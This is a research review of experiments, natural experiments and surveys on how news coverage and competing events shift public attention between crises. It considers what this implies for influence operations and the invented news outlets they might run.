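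2. A pack of two to five outlets, 3.1 on average, volunteered to cover it. They agreed on a narrower subject and wrote about one article each.
3. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no big news in that area.
4. They tossed a coin to decide which of the two weeks would get the articles.
5. The outlets published and promoted the articles as usual, normally on the Tuesday. In the other week they tried not to run more than usual on the subject.
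6. The researchers compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in the two weeks.

On the first day, posts about the policy area rose by 19.4%, or 4,442 posts. The effect then shrank to near zero by the sixth day. Over the six days, the articles led to 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of an average day's posts on the subject, or 10.4% of the week's. On the first day, 3,287 more people than normal posted, so the increase did not come only from the usual people posting more.

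This took only a few extra articles. In an ordinary week, the outlets in a pack together published 7.72 articles on the policy area, and the experiment added 2.94. Most of the extra discussion was about other parts of the policy area. The articles' own subject got about 570 extra posts, and the other parts got about 22 times as many. For example, an article on a protest in support of young immigrants might mostly lead to posts about immigration in general. If this holds more widely, an influence operation could draw attention to an issue even when its own story gets little.

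The size of the effect is very uncertain. King, Schneer and White kept adding experiments until the result was statistically significant on three checks in a row. Stopping then saved money on expensive experiments, but it tends to make an effect look larger than it is. Their rough confidence interval runs from about zero to twice the estimate, so the true number of extra posts could be anywhere from almost none to around 26,000.

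Results also varied widely around the average. In the median experiment of the 35, first-day posts were only about 5% higher in the week with the articles. They were lower in at least a quarter of the experiments and about ten times as high in the most successful one. The same inequality makes a very large number of cheap posts look attractive to an operator. But the typical result was small even though professional journalists chose subjects they thought would interest readers.

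Among Twitter posts that took a side, the share agreeing with the articles also rose, by about 2.3 percentage points by the end of the week. This result is less certain than the one on volume, and reached statistical significance only when the researchers combined five or six days of data. It also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because people who already agreed may simply have spoken up. Opponents posted more as well, so an operation that tries to bury a topic by attacking it in print may instead get both sides talking about it.

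### From real outlets to fake ones

The 10.4% does not show what a network of fake news sites could achieve, because the outlets in the experiment already had readers and a new site would have to find them. The outlets were small compared with the New York Times, but they included The Nation, Ms. Magazine and Truthout, whose readers already cared about politics. Audience estimates exist for 18 of the 33 outlets in the final experiments and range from almost 30,000 to about 1.5 million visitors a month. The outlets also promoted their articles through social media, advertising and email lists. As King, Schneer and White point out, the articles could plausibly affect the national conversation only if some people read them.

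The weeks were also unusually quiet. The researchers checked 18 of the experiments against the evening news on the three big American networks. Of roughly 4,000 stories, only 29 were on the same topic as the experiment running at the time. In a crisis, by contrast, newsrooms all cover the same events at once. An article on water policy may set off a discussion in a quiet week but not during a war.

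Crises are also much larger topics. The policy areas in the experiment drew about 21,000 posts a day. If a war drew a million a day, a figure invented for illustration, the same 13,166 extra posts would add about 0.2% to its total over six days. King, Schneer and White report that their effects were about a hundredth of the size of the Twitter activity around a new episode of the television drama *Scandal*.

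The experiment also measured discussion on Twitter, not how important people thought an issue was. Someone can post about water and still tell a pollster that inflation is the country's biggest problem. The researchers hand-checked 200 posts and judged that 28 came from bots and 90 were retweets. Bots were equally common in both kinds of week, so they are unlikely to explain the effect. The experiment didn't measure whether other topics lost posts, so the 13,166 posts could have added to what people were already discussing without crowding anything out.

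King, Schneer and White also looked informally at the effect of a surprising New York Times story on fracking and drinking water, published at a quiet time. Posts about water quality rose by more than 300% in a day. They picked the example after the fact and had no control week, so it is much weaker evidence than the 35 experiments. But it suggests that an operation would gain far more from getting one story into a large newspaper than from running many small sites of its own.

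### Knowledge without opinion

*Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) found that a few articles mostly don't change people's opinions, at least in the short run, even if they can move a national discussion. The team worked with Focus Online, a German news site that reaches about 45% of the country's adult internet users each month. Between December 2022 and October 2023, they ran four experiments, on crime, unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap, with about 15,000 participants in all.

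Visitors who agreed to take part saw a copy of the homepage that the researchers controlled, with a short true or false story on the topic. One true story, for example, said that crime in Germany had fallen for the fifth year in a row, and the false version said it had risen for the fifth year in a row. The story appeared either as ordinary Focus Online news or as an advertisement from TruthExpress.de, an outlet the researchers had invented. As soon as a participant clicked or scrolled to move on, the page closed and three questions appeared, covering the facts, a related attitude and a policy. The researchers then told participants what they had changed.

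Seeing the true story instead of the false one made a large difference to factual knowledge. When the crime story appeared as news, 68.5% of people who saw the true version said correctly that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one. The invented outlet also had a large effect:

| Topic | Effect of a news story on correct answers (percentage points) | Effect of an advertisement from the invented outlet (percentage points) |
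|---|---|---|
| Crime | 33 | 24 |
| Unemployment | 24 | 16 |
| Renewable energy | 30 | 17 |
| Gender pay gap | 23 | 11 |

The effects on attitudes and policy preferences were close to zero. People who had just read that crime was rising did not feel noticeably less safe walking alone after dark, and were no more supportive of facial recognition cameras in public places. Anand and colleagues report one shift of about 5 points in a policy preference, after the invented outlet's story on renewable energy. But they made 16 such comparisons (four topics, two kinds of outlet and two questions), and chance alone would produce about one result like that.

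The knowledge effects may be less impressive than they look. Participants answered within moments of seeing the story, so some may have just repeated it, and the experiment doesn't show how many would still have believed it a week later. The attitude questions were also not closely related to the stories. For example, national crime figures may have little to do with how safe people feel on their own street.

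Anand and colleagues did not measure issue salience, because they did not ask participants how important crime was compared with other problems. Adding that question would not have shown whether covering crime makes it seem more important, since every version of the homepage carried a crime story. Comparing the true story with the false one shows only what difference the facts made. To measure the effect of coverage itself, the researchers would have needed another group who saw only the bread recipes used as filler.

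The results on opinion therefore can't settle the question about attention. A story might change nobody's position on facial recognition but still make crime the first issue people mention to a pollster. The national experiments suggest that coverage can get people talking about an issue, and the New Haven experiments suggest that it can make them rate the issue as more important. An evaluation that measured only changes of opinion would have missed both effects, because neither requires people to change sides.

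### Outlets that nobody has heard of

*The Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* (Peterson and Allamong, 2022) tests separately whether people choose to read an outlet and whether its stories affect them once they do, two questions that most media experiments combine. It reports five studies within two surveys of Americans, with 6,042 and 5,068 respondents. Respondents first picked the outlet they most wanted to read from a list of four or five. Regardless of their choice, the researchers then randomly assigned them an article from a familiar outlet, the same article under an unfamiliar outlet's name, or no article.

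The familiar outlets were USA Today and large newspapers from the respondent's own state. The unfamiliar ones were partisan local websites, the Russian state outlet RT, and fictional newspapers, which the researchers named by joining a state's name to a word such as "Times" or "Tribune". Some real operations have used similar tactics, including Russian accounts that posed as local American news.

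People chose the unfamiliar outlets 14% of the time, compared with 38% for the familiar ones. But once people read an article, the outlet's name made hardly any difference to how much their opinions changed. Articles from familiar outlets moved opinion by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and the same articles from unfamiliar outlets moved it by 0.10. A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 54th. People who had avoided the unfamiliar outlet when they had the choice changed their opinions just as much as people who had picked it.

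Inattention doesn't explain this, because 74% of readers could name the outlet afterwards. Peterson and Allamong think that people give an unknown outlet the benefit of the doubt, while trust in established ones has fallen. Respondents trusted the unfamiliar outlets only slightly less than the familiar ones (0.44 against 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1). The unfamiliar outlets' names probably helped, because they sounded like those of ordinary newspapers. Earlier research found that people largely distrust unknown sites with names like angrypatriotmovement.com.

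Respondents chose the invented newspapers more often than RT. About 22% picked the invented paper from a list of four, close to the 25% expected if everyone had chosen at random, and some 35% said they had heard of it. Only 3% picked RT from a list of five. This suggests that a foreign government would do better to publish under a dull local name than under its own.

Most of the five studies measured opinions on subjects such as state taxes, but one came closer to measuring salience. Respondents read an article about the damage cyberattacks could do to the United States, then answered questions about how worried they were. The article raised concern by 0.08 standard deviations when it was labelled as coming from USA Today and by 0.07 when it was labelled as coming from RT. Being more worried about cyberattacks is not quite the same as ranking them above other problems, which the researchers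 did not ask about. Still, this is direct evidence that a story labelled as coming from a Russian state outlet can make Americans more concerned about a threat.

These results seem to conflict with those from Focus Online, where opinions hardly moved. The difference may be mostly due to design. Peterson and Allamong gave people a whole article and asked about its exact subject, whereas Anand and colleagues gave them a headline and a few sentences and asked about something more loosely connected. The effects that Peterson and Allamong found are also small. On a yes-or-no question, 0.10 standard deviations is at most about 5 percentage points, and the margin of error in each Focus Online experiment was roughly 3 to 5 points. A single experiment could have missed an effect of that size, although it is less likely that all four did.

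### What an invented outlet would need

Taken together, the two studies of invented outlets suggest that the hard part for an operation is getting people to see its stories, not getting them to accept the stories as news. A rough way to express this is to multiply the chance that somebody chooses an outlet by the effect of its article once read:

average effect = chance of reading × effect on a reader

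For the familiar outlets this gives 0.38 × 0.11, or about 0.042 standard deviations. For the unfamiliar ones it gives 0.14 × 0.10, or 0.014, a third as much. Nearly all of the difference comes from the first number in each product. The 14% figure is far too high for the real world, where an invented outlet competes with thousands of others rather than three or four on a list. If one person in 10,000 came across its article, the average effect would be 0.00001 standard deviations, which is too small for any survey to detect.

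Experiments in which participants agree in advance to read something, including most trials of AI-written persuasion, measure the effect on readers but in effect assume that everyone sees the material. If almost nobody sees an operation's material, increasing its effect on readers would help only slightly. Generative AI makes it much cheaper to fill an invented newspaper with professional-looking articles. Peterson and Allamong's results suggest that such articles are good enough to influence the people who read them, but producing more of them doesn't by itself bring in readers.

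An operation can, however, buy access to an established outlet's readers. Advertising space on Focus Online, one of Germany's largest news sites, put an outlet with no reputation in front of the site's readers, and had between half and three quarters of the effect on their knowledge that the site's own news had. This kind of space is easy to get. Anand and colleagues wrote a false story and offered to pay a major outlet to run it as sponsored content. The outlet quickly accepted, and the researchers then withdrew for ethical reasons. They note that editors often don't know what appears in the sponsored part of their site until it is published.

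Buying attention this way costs money for each reader, even when AI makes the writing nearly free. It is also unclear how many advertisements it would take to change which crisis people care about. The New Haven viewers saw 15 minutes or more of television on one subject over several days, and the German readers saw a few sentences once.

An easier way to reach readers is to have other people share the story. Peterson and Allamong suggest that recommendations on social media may help unknown outlets overcome their disadvantage, because a reader who finds an article in a friend's post doesn't have to choose the outlet. The experiments on Facebook news and on trending lists also suggest that people can respond to issues they did not seek out. But none of these experiments tested whether real users would share an invented outlet's stories.

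## Natural experiments on competition between news events

Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, ask whether unrelated news can decide which disasters get help. They start with two storms in India. One killed 278 people in May 1999, on the same day that a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television news covered the shooting extensively because the Columbine massacre had happened only a month earlier. It did not cover the storm, and the storm's victims received no relief from the US government. About a year before, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people. The American ambassador declared that storm a disaster, and its victims received relief.

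A natural experiment uses real-world variation that is close to random in place of random assignment. For example, Olympic organisers set the dates of the Games years ahead, and those dates are unrelated to how many people die in an earthquake. Any two disasters can differ in many ways, but researchers can compare thousands of them. If disasters during the Games get less coverage than similar disasters at other times, the Games are probably the reason. This method addresses the main weakness of the correlational studies, where the same events could drive both coverage and concern. It also tests real crises on national television, which the randomised experiments did not.

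### How full the news is

Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. They searched an archive of American network newscasts for stories that named both the country and the type of disaster, from two days before each disaster to 40 days after. The networks covered about 10% of the disasters. The Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, generally the first US agency on the scene, provided relief in 19% of them.

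Eisensee and Strömberg then measured news pressure, which is how full the news already is with other major stories. They counted the minutes that ABC, CBS and NBC each spent on the first three segments of their half-hour evening newscasts, because editors put the biggest stories first and gave them more time. News pressure was the median across the newscasts. On 5 August 1968, during the Republican convention, the three networks spent 490, 430 and 600 seconds on these segments, so news pressure was 490 seconds, or about eight minutes. On the day of O.J. Simpson's acquittal in 1995, it reached 16.5 minutes, and NBC covered nothing else. For each disaster, they averaged news pressure over the following 40 days.

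The second measure was whether the Olympics took place just after the disaster. The networks ran an average of 3.6 stories a day about the Olympics during the Games.

### From competing news to disaster relief

A simple comparison of disasters with and without coverage would be misleading, because severe disasters get both more coverage and more relief. Eisensee and Strömberg instead used competing news as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes coverage but has no other link to relief. The method has three steps, each adjusting for the country, the type of disaster, the month and the year:

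1. Estimate the effect of competing news on coverage. Each extra minute of news pressure lowered the chance that the networks covered a disaster by 1.63 percentage points.
2. Estimate the effect of competing news on relief. The same extra minute lowered the chance of relief by 1.19 points.
3. Divide the second effect by the first: 1.19 ÷ 1.63 = 0.73.

If competing news affects relief only by pushing disasters off the air, then about 73 of every 100 disasters that lost coverage also lost relief. The same calculation for the Olympics gives 114 of every 100, an impossible result that shows how imprecise the method is. Using both measures together and controlling for the numbers of people killed and affected, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raised the chance of relief by 68 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18 points to more than 100.

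That estimate applies only to disasters that the networks would cover on a quiet day but not on a busy one. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake was certain to receive relief whatever else was in the news, and many small floods had no chance of it. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect of coverage is unlikely to exceed 16 points.

The effect of competing news itself is smaller again. An extra 2.4 minutes of news pressure, a large change by the standards of the data, lowered the chance of coverage by 4 points and of relief by 3. The Olympics lowered them by about 5 and 6 points. Converted into deaths, these effects look much larger, because the chance of relief rises only slowly with the death toll. News pressure ranged from 4.42 to 14.19 minutes, a gap of 9.77. In the version of the analysis that controls for deaths, each minute lowers the chance of relief by 0.0078,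 and each unit of the logarithm of deaths raises it by 0.0442. The number of deaths needed to cancel out the gap is therefore:

ratio of deaths = e^(0.0078 × 9.77 ÷ 0.0442) ≈ 5.6

To have the same chance of relief, a disaster at the busiest time for news had to kill about six times as many people as one at the quietest time. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many as one on an ordinary day.

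Big news may distract officials as well as editors, so an ambassador might neglect a flood during a political scandal even if the networks covered it. To check this, Eisensee and Strömberg dropped the third of observations with the highest news pressure in each year, reasoning that a quiet week alone shouldn't make officials more generous. The estimated effect of coverage barely changed, though it became much less precise. The link between the Olympics and relief was also just as strong after they dropped the four Games that had caused political disputes.

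A bigger limitation for the question of public attention is that they measured what officials did. Coverage might lead citizens to lobby for relief, or make the public consider a disaster more important. But officials might also act because relief brings good publicity, or because they assume anything on television matters to voters. The last two explanations don't require the public to have noticed the disaster.

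Stories about disasters also don't always compete with one another. A disaster was about 7% more likely to get coverage if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. This finding resembles the one-way attraction Zhu found between some issues, and it suggests that an operation promoting one war to draw attention away from another might remind editors of both.

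### Which disasters get covered

Competing news matters most for disasters that are already close to the edge of the news, and the type of disaster largely determines which ones those are. Eisensee and Strömberg calculated how many deaths each type needed, for every death in a volcanic eruption, to have the same chance of coverage:

| Type of disaster | Share covered by the networks | Deaths needed per volcano death |
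|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Fire | 14% | 12 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

The last figure is very rough. The data include only 38 food shortages, and the calculation uses an exponential, so changing the food-shortage estimate alone by one standard error would multiply or divide the ratio by about five. The table's ranking is more reliable than its numbers. Famines and droughts kill slowly and produce few dramatic pictures, so they rarely make the evening news even when they kill far more people than other disasters.

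Coverage also depended on where a disaster happened. After adjusting for the type of disaster and the number of people affected, a disaster needed 3 deaths in South and Central America, 43 in Asia, 45 in Africa and 91 in the Pacific to have the same chance of coverage as a disaster with one death in Europe.

Recent online news from around the world also favours sudden disasters. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, analysed more than 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 sources in 123 countries. For each of 3,769 disasters, they measured how much more often foreign media mentioned the affected country in the three days after the disaster. Mentions rose by 7.4% after earthquakes, 2.9% after technological disasters such as transport accidents, 2.1% after wildfires and 1.3% after storms. They found no reliable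 increase after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

These percentages understate how much the media covered the disasters, because the researchers counted every article that mentioned the country, including those on its football or elections. A deadly flood in a large country could add hundreds of articles and still produce almost no percentage increase.

Coverage rose substantially once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people, and deaths raised coverage more when the country reporting the disaster had strong social ties to the country it struck. Fetzer and Garg's statistical model predicts that German media would react about as much to a storm that killed 100 people in Bangladesh as to one that killed 43 in Italy or 62 in Mexico. Indian media would react as much to 45 deaths in Bangladesh as to 100 in Italy. The model explains only about 19% of the variation in coverage, so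 these are rough averages. Still, they suggest that the same crisis is much easier to push out of the news in some countries than in others.

News coverage of wars is similarly unequal. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Humanitarian Crisis Coverage Report* (2025) counted 78,667 articles on ten humanitarian crises, mostly in Western English-language outlets. Gaza, with an average of 58.5 articles a day, and Ukraine, with 19.4, dominated the coverage of the ten, which also included Sudan and Ethiopia. An operation to make the public forget Ukraine would target a crisis with far more coverage than the marginal disasters in Eisensee and Strömberg's study.

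### Whether attention moves money

Eisensee and Strömberg studied only American relief. Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright interviewed 30 senior policymakers in 16 donor countries, and their results suggest that the effect exists elsewhere but is limited to emergency aid. According to City, University of London's *16 country study shows how news shapes governments humanitarian aid* (2021), intense national coverage led the public, civil society and elected officials to press for this aid, whether or not the crisis merited it. Emergency aid comes from relatively small reserve budgets. The University of Edinburgh's account of the study adds that intense coverage did not affect the much larger annual budgets for humanitarian aid.

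Policymakers said they gave "forgotten crises" extra money from those annual budgets because they assumed that other governments followed the news more than they did. They may prefer not to admit that television influences them, so their accounts may not be reliable. If the accounts are right, pushing a crisis out of the news could reduce its emergency funding while slightly protecting its annual funding.

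Private donors also respond to coverage. *Media Coverage & Charitable Giving After the 2004 Tsunami* found that each extra minute of nightly news about the Indian Ocean tsunami was associated with a rise in online donations to the typical relief agency of 13.2% of its daily average, and a 700-word story in the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal with a rise of 18.2%. The analysis controlled for the timing of coverage, but new reports of deaths could still have prompted both the stories and the donations. It also concerns a single, exceptionally large disaster.

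More attention to one cause can take money from another. *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* (Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, 2020) compared donations to the American Red Cross with donations to American political candidates between 2006 and 2011. In the six weeks after a foreign natural disaster that killed at least 400 people, Red Cross donations rose by 34.9% and political donations fell by 18.8%. At average levels of giving, each extra dollar given to the Red Cross was associated with a 42-cent fall in political donations.

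Political advertising provides a test of the reverse effect. American television markets have fixed borders, so neighbouring counties can see very different numbers of campaign advertisements. Where political advertising was 10% higher, political donations were 0.20% higher and Red Cross donations were 0.14% lower. Annual tax data showed a similar fall in charitable giving, so donors did not make up the difference later in the year.

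The advertising result is especially relevant to influence operations because the advertisements, unlike the Olympics, were content that someone made and paid to distribute, and they drew money away from an unrelated cause. However, the effect was small and came from campaigns that buy television time on a scale few covert operations could match. The study also can't distinguish the effect of attention from the effect of limited budgets. Someone who gives $100 to a candidate has $100 less for earthquake victims, even if they think about the earthquake just as much.

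### Acting while the news is busy

Governments can benefit from competing news they didn't create. On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, Jo Moore, an adviser to the British government, sent a memo calling it "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". Three studies test whether other people in power also take advantage of busy news days.

Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, examined daily records of Israeli and Palestinian attacks between 2000 and 2011. They first confirmed that other news crowds out coverage of the conflict. When an attack had just taken place, four extra minutes of news pressure lowered the chance of any coverage on the American evening news by 3.2 percentage points, roughly a third, and shortened the coverage by 25%.

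They then listed events that the Israeli government could have foreseen and that dominated American news, such as elections, presidential inaugurations and the football World Cup. They left out State of the Union addresses and party conventions, where politicians often talk about foreign policy. According to Zhuravskaya's summary in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines* (2017), Israeli forces carried out deadly attacks on 53.2% of the days just before these events, compared with 38.7% of other days. Palestinian attacks showed no such pattern.

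The evidence that this was deliberate is indirect, since Durante and Zhuravskaya had no access to orders or plans. But several of their tests are hard to explain in any other way:

- Israeli attacks did not increase around American natural disasters, which also fill the news but which nobody can plan for.
- The timing of targeted killings, which the army considers too urgent to delay, did not follow American news.
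- Attacks with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians, followed the news calendar, but attacks with light weapons did not.
- Attacks matched the next day's news pressure better than the same day's. Next-day reports were much more likely to show funerals and interviews with victims' relatives.

Elections and inaugurations also keep American officials busy, so Israel might partly have been avoiding diplomatic pressure. That would not explain why the attacks were timed around the next day's television news. The data could not show whether the army cancelled attacks on quiet news days or only postponed them.

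American presidents seem to do something similar. In *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, Djourelova and Durante (2019) studied 1,647 executive orders signed from 1979 to 2016. These orders let a president direct the government without a vote in Congress. When the opposing party controlled Congress, the chance that the president signed an order rose from about 10% to 12.3% if the following day had five extra minutes of news pressure. They found no such effect when the president's own party controlled Congress and criticism was less likely. As in the Israeli case, the effect appeared only for predictable news.

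The gain for presidents was probably modest. Signing an order raised the chance of a television story about executive orders by only 1.4 percentage points, so most orders would have gone unnoticed whenever they were signed. High news pressure cut the time newscasts spent on these orders, but its effect on whether they ran a story was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Members of Congress changed their behaviour after distractions they had not foreseen. Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan (2018), in *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress*, studied 200 natural disasters in the United States and votes on 1,525 bills in the House of Representatives. Evening news coverage of politics fell by about 0.6 minutes on the day a disaster struck and took about three days to recover. On that day and the next, the correlation between interest groups' campaign donations and representatives'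 votes more than doubled, even for representatives from unaffected states. Kaplan and colleagues found no sign that party leaders had moved sensitive votes to those days, so representatives seem to have reacted to a lack of scrutiny without arranging it.

In all three cases, the people who benefited produced no content. The Israeli army and the presidents needed only to know when other news was scheduled and to control when they acted. The representatives didn't need to know the schedule. Timing an event this way takes fewer resources than flooding a topic with other posts, and it leaves no fake accounts to find. Generative AI adds little to it. But it only works for someone who controls the timing of the event they want to hide, as a government does when it launches an offensive but not when journalists uncover a massacre.

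### Whether manufactured material could compete

Real events can clearly push a crisis out of the news. It is doubtful whether this extends to manufactured events, because the Olympics and the Simpson verdict were large, real events that every network covered at once.

The 2.4 extra minutes of news pressure that lowered coverage by 4 percentage points were a daily average over 40 days, or 96 minutes of top stories in total. Because the measure uses the median newscast, filling one network's evening news would hardly change it. An operation would need roughly an hour and a half of extra lead coverage on at least two of the three big networks to slightly lower the chance that they covered a minor disaster. Matching the Olympics would require getting between three and four stories onto national television every evening for about two weeks.

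Even real disasters often fail to displace important news. Kaplan and colleagues found that large foreign disasters barely affected American coverage of politics. Before domestic disasters such as hurricanes, the evening news ran more stories about them but no fewer about politics. The researchers suggest that editors first cut lighter material, such as celebrity news. A fake story that reached the evening news would probably also displace lighter stories before it displaced coverage of a war.

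A minor crisis is a more realistic target. The networks covered only 3% of food shortages and 4% of droughts, and most disasters that made the news did so on only one day. A single extra story on the right evening could therefore, in principle, displace the only report a drought would have received. But an operation could rarely predict which story an editor would drop, and few foreign governments have a reason to hide a drought in another country.

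Truth matters because it is why newsrooms all cover the same event. When a volcano erupts, each newsroom can confirm it independently, and none wants to be the only one without the story. Careful journalists can't confirm a fabricated event, so it is likely to stay with the outlets that check least. To get around this, an operation needs a story that newsrooms can't ignore. It can stage a real event, like the pig heads left outside mosques in and around Paris, or fabricate one that journalists then debunk, since a report exposing a hoax also takes up airtime.

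The evidence from television may understate what is possible online, where most influence operations work. A half-hour newscast has to drop one story to add another. A news site can publish both, so stories compete mainly over which ones readers see and choose. On social media, crowding can also vary from person to person. An operation that filled the feeds of a few thousand people with stories about border crime could crowd out Ukraine for them without any newsroom noticing, and a measure of news pressure based on national television would not detect it. The operation would still depend on the platform's ranking system to show those people its posts, which would compete with everything else they follow.

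Adding to a real distraction would be easier for most operations than inventing one. During a war in the Middle East, editors and readers are already turning away from other crises, and an operation can promote true stories that newsrooms have confirmed.

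## Surveys and social media data when a new crisis arrives

When a new crisis dominates the news, people may stop caring about the old one, or they may care as much as before but talk about it less. The natural experiments on competing news can't separate these two outcomes, because they measured broadcasts, donations and official decisions. Surveys and social media data can roughly tell them apart. Much of this research concerns how Covid-19 affected interest in climate change, but some recent work looks at wars.

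### Two hypotheses

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that people can only worry so much, so when they become more concerned about one threat they become less concerned about others. The Association for Psychological Science credits the term to a 1991 paper by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. The psychologist Elke Weber applied it to climate change, warning in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) that frightening people about global warming might make them neglect other dangers.

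Weber's main evidence was an experiment with Argentine farmers, who made planting decisions in two scenarios and rated several worries from 0 to 10. The second scenario added a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. In that scenario, the farmers worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political risk was the same. In both scenarios, farmers who worried more about the climate tended to worry less about politics (correlations of −0.50 and −0.47). Weber mentions no comparison group that repeated the task without the forecast, so answering the same questions twice may explain some of the change.

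The finite pool of attention is a weaker hypothesis than the finite pool of worry. It holds that people who attend more to one threat attend less to others, whether or not they worry less about them. When an epidemic breaks out during a distant war, people should rate the war as less worrying than before if worry is finite. If only attention is finite, they should read and post less about the war but still rate it as equally worrying in surveys.

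### Climate change during the pandemic

Covid-19 was a good test because it arrived suddenly and affected almost everyone. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Ratings of how serious climate change was did not change significantly on three of the four measures. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", ratings fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and caused by humans. After three months of lockdown, 42% called climate change a bigger future threat to the UK than Covid-19, while 43% said the reverse. For the world as a whole, 55% thought climate change was the bigger threat and 33% thought Covid-19 was.

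Over the same period, Twitter users talked about climate change much less. In a set of almost 124 million tweets from the UK, the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% before March 2020 to 0.064% afterwards. Extra tweets about the pandemic can't easily explain the fall, because they would have had to more than double the total number of tweets. Only 1.5% of the later tweets contained the word "covid", though others will have used words such as "lockdown".

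The survey has two weaknesses as a test of worry. Evensen and colleagues asked whether climate change was real and serious, which is not quite the same as asking whether people felt worried. The 14 months between the surveys also included the Australian wildfires and large climate protests, which may have raised concern by about as much as the pandemic lowered it.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. An early presentation of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, lists about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As attention to Covid-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not.

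The changes in the survey answers were small. In the supplement to an early version of the paper, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of daily Covid-19 cases was associated with people thinking about climate change 0.01 points less and worrying about it 0.01 points more. Worry about the economy rose by 0.06 points, and news coverage and tweets about the economy also increased. A new crisis can therefore draw attention to the issues it affects, which is consistent with the one-way attraction Zhu found between some issues.

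Sisco and colleagues found that Americans who worried more about Covid-19 also worried more about climate change, by about half a point for each extra point of worry about the virus. On its own, this comparison is weak evidence against a finite pool of worry, because anxious people may worry about everything. But when they followed the same people over time, those who became more worried about Covid-19 also tended to become more worried about climate change.

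### Evidence from tweets for a finite pool of worry

Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, came to a different conclusion. They analysed tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021, nearly 19 million of them according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). People tweeted less about climate change on days with more Covid-19 cases and deaths. The number of these tweets fell even though more people were using Twitter and large wildfires were burning in the United States.

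Both hypotheses predict a fall in the number of tweets. Smirnov and Hsieh's main evidence for a finite pool of worry is that the remaining tweets contained less fear and anger when the pandemic was worse. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) repeated the test on nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022, using three standard methods of scoring emotional language. It controlled for media coverage of climate change, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 election. Fear and anxiety again fell during surges of Covid-19, most in 2020 and less in each of the next two years.

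This pattern could also arise if nobody worried less. Suppose 100 people tweet about climate change in a normal week: 50 anxious members of the public, and 50 scientists and companies writing in a neutral tone. During a surge, 30 of the anxious people tweet about the virus instead. The anxious share of climate tweets falls from 50% to 29% (20 out of 70), although all 50 are as worried as before. To rule this out, researchers would need to follow the same users over time and ask them how worried they were.

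### Why the measures disagree

Social media posts show which subjects people raise unprompted. Most survey questions name the subject, so someone who hasn't thought about climate change for a month can still sincerely tell an interviewer that it is very serious. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, suggest that people may also exaggerate their concern in surveys because it sounds good. They found that links about climate change fell from 0.25% of all links Americans shared on Facebook to 0.05% in spring 2020, and that the absolute number fell too.

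Survey results also vary with how much respondents have to choose between issues. Lampard, Graham and Jarvis (2024), in *Did Increased Media Coverage of Climate Change and the COVID19 Pandemic Affect…*, asked 6,082 adults three questions in four surveys during 2021. More than 80% were fairly or very concerned about climate change in every survey, peaking at 89% in January and February, when Covid-19 restrictions were strictest. The share who put climate change and the environment among the country's three most important issues stayed between 41% and 44%. But only 8% called it the single most important issue in January and February, compared with 16% to 19% later in the year.

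| Measure of interest in climate change | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of links shared on Facebook, US | Spisak and colleagues | Fell from 0.25% to 0.05% |
| Share of tweets, UK | Evensen and colleagues | Fell from 0.145% to 0.064% |
| Single most important issue, UK, 2021 | Lampard and colleagues | 8% under the strictest restrictions, 16% to 19% later |
| Among the three most important issues, UK, 2021 | Lampard and colleagues | 41% to 44% throughout |
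| Seriousness, rated separately, UK | Evensen and colleagues | Three of four measures unchanged |

Answers to the question about the single most important issue probably changed because people put Covid-19 first, not because they cared less about the climate. More than 70% named the virus in the first survey. Lampard and colleagues surveyed different people each time and had no survey from before the pandemic, so they could not observe anyone changing their answer.

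Beiser-McGrath (2022), in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, compared the same people's answers before and during the pandemic, using a British panel surveyed in November 2019 and June 2020. The share naming climate change or the environment as the most important issue fell by 0.8 percentage points, or 1.1 points after adjusting for income and political position. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 meant putting the environment fully ahead of the economy, answers fell by about a quarter of a point. This second result is harder to explain by Covid-19 displacing the environment as the top issue, because the question didn't mention the virus. But the question made people weigh the environment against the economy when many had just seen their jobs threatened, and it measures opinions about priorities as well as concern.

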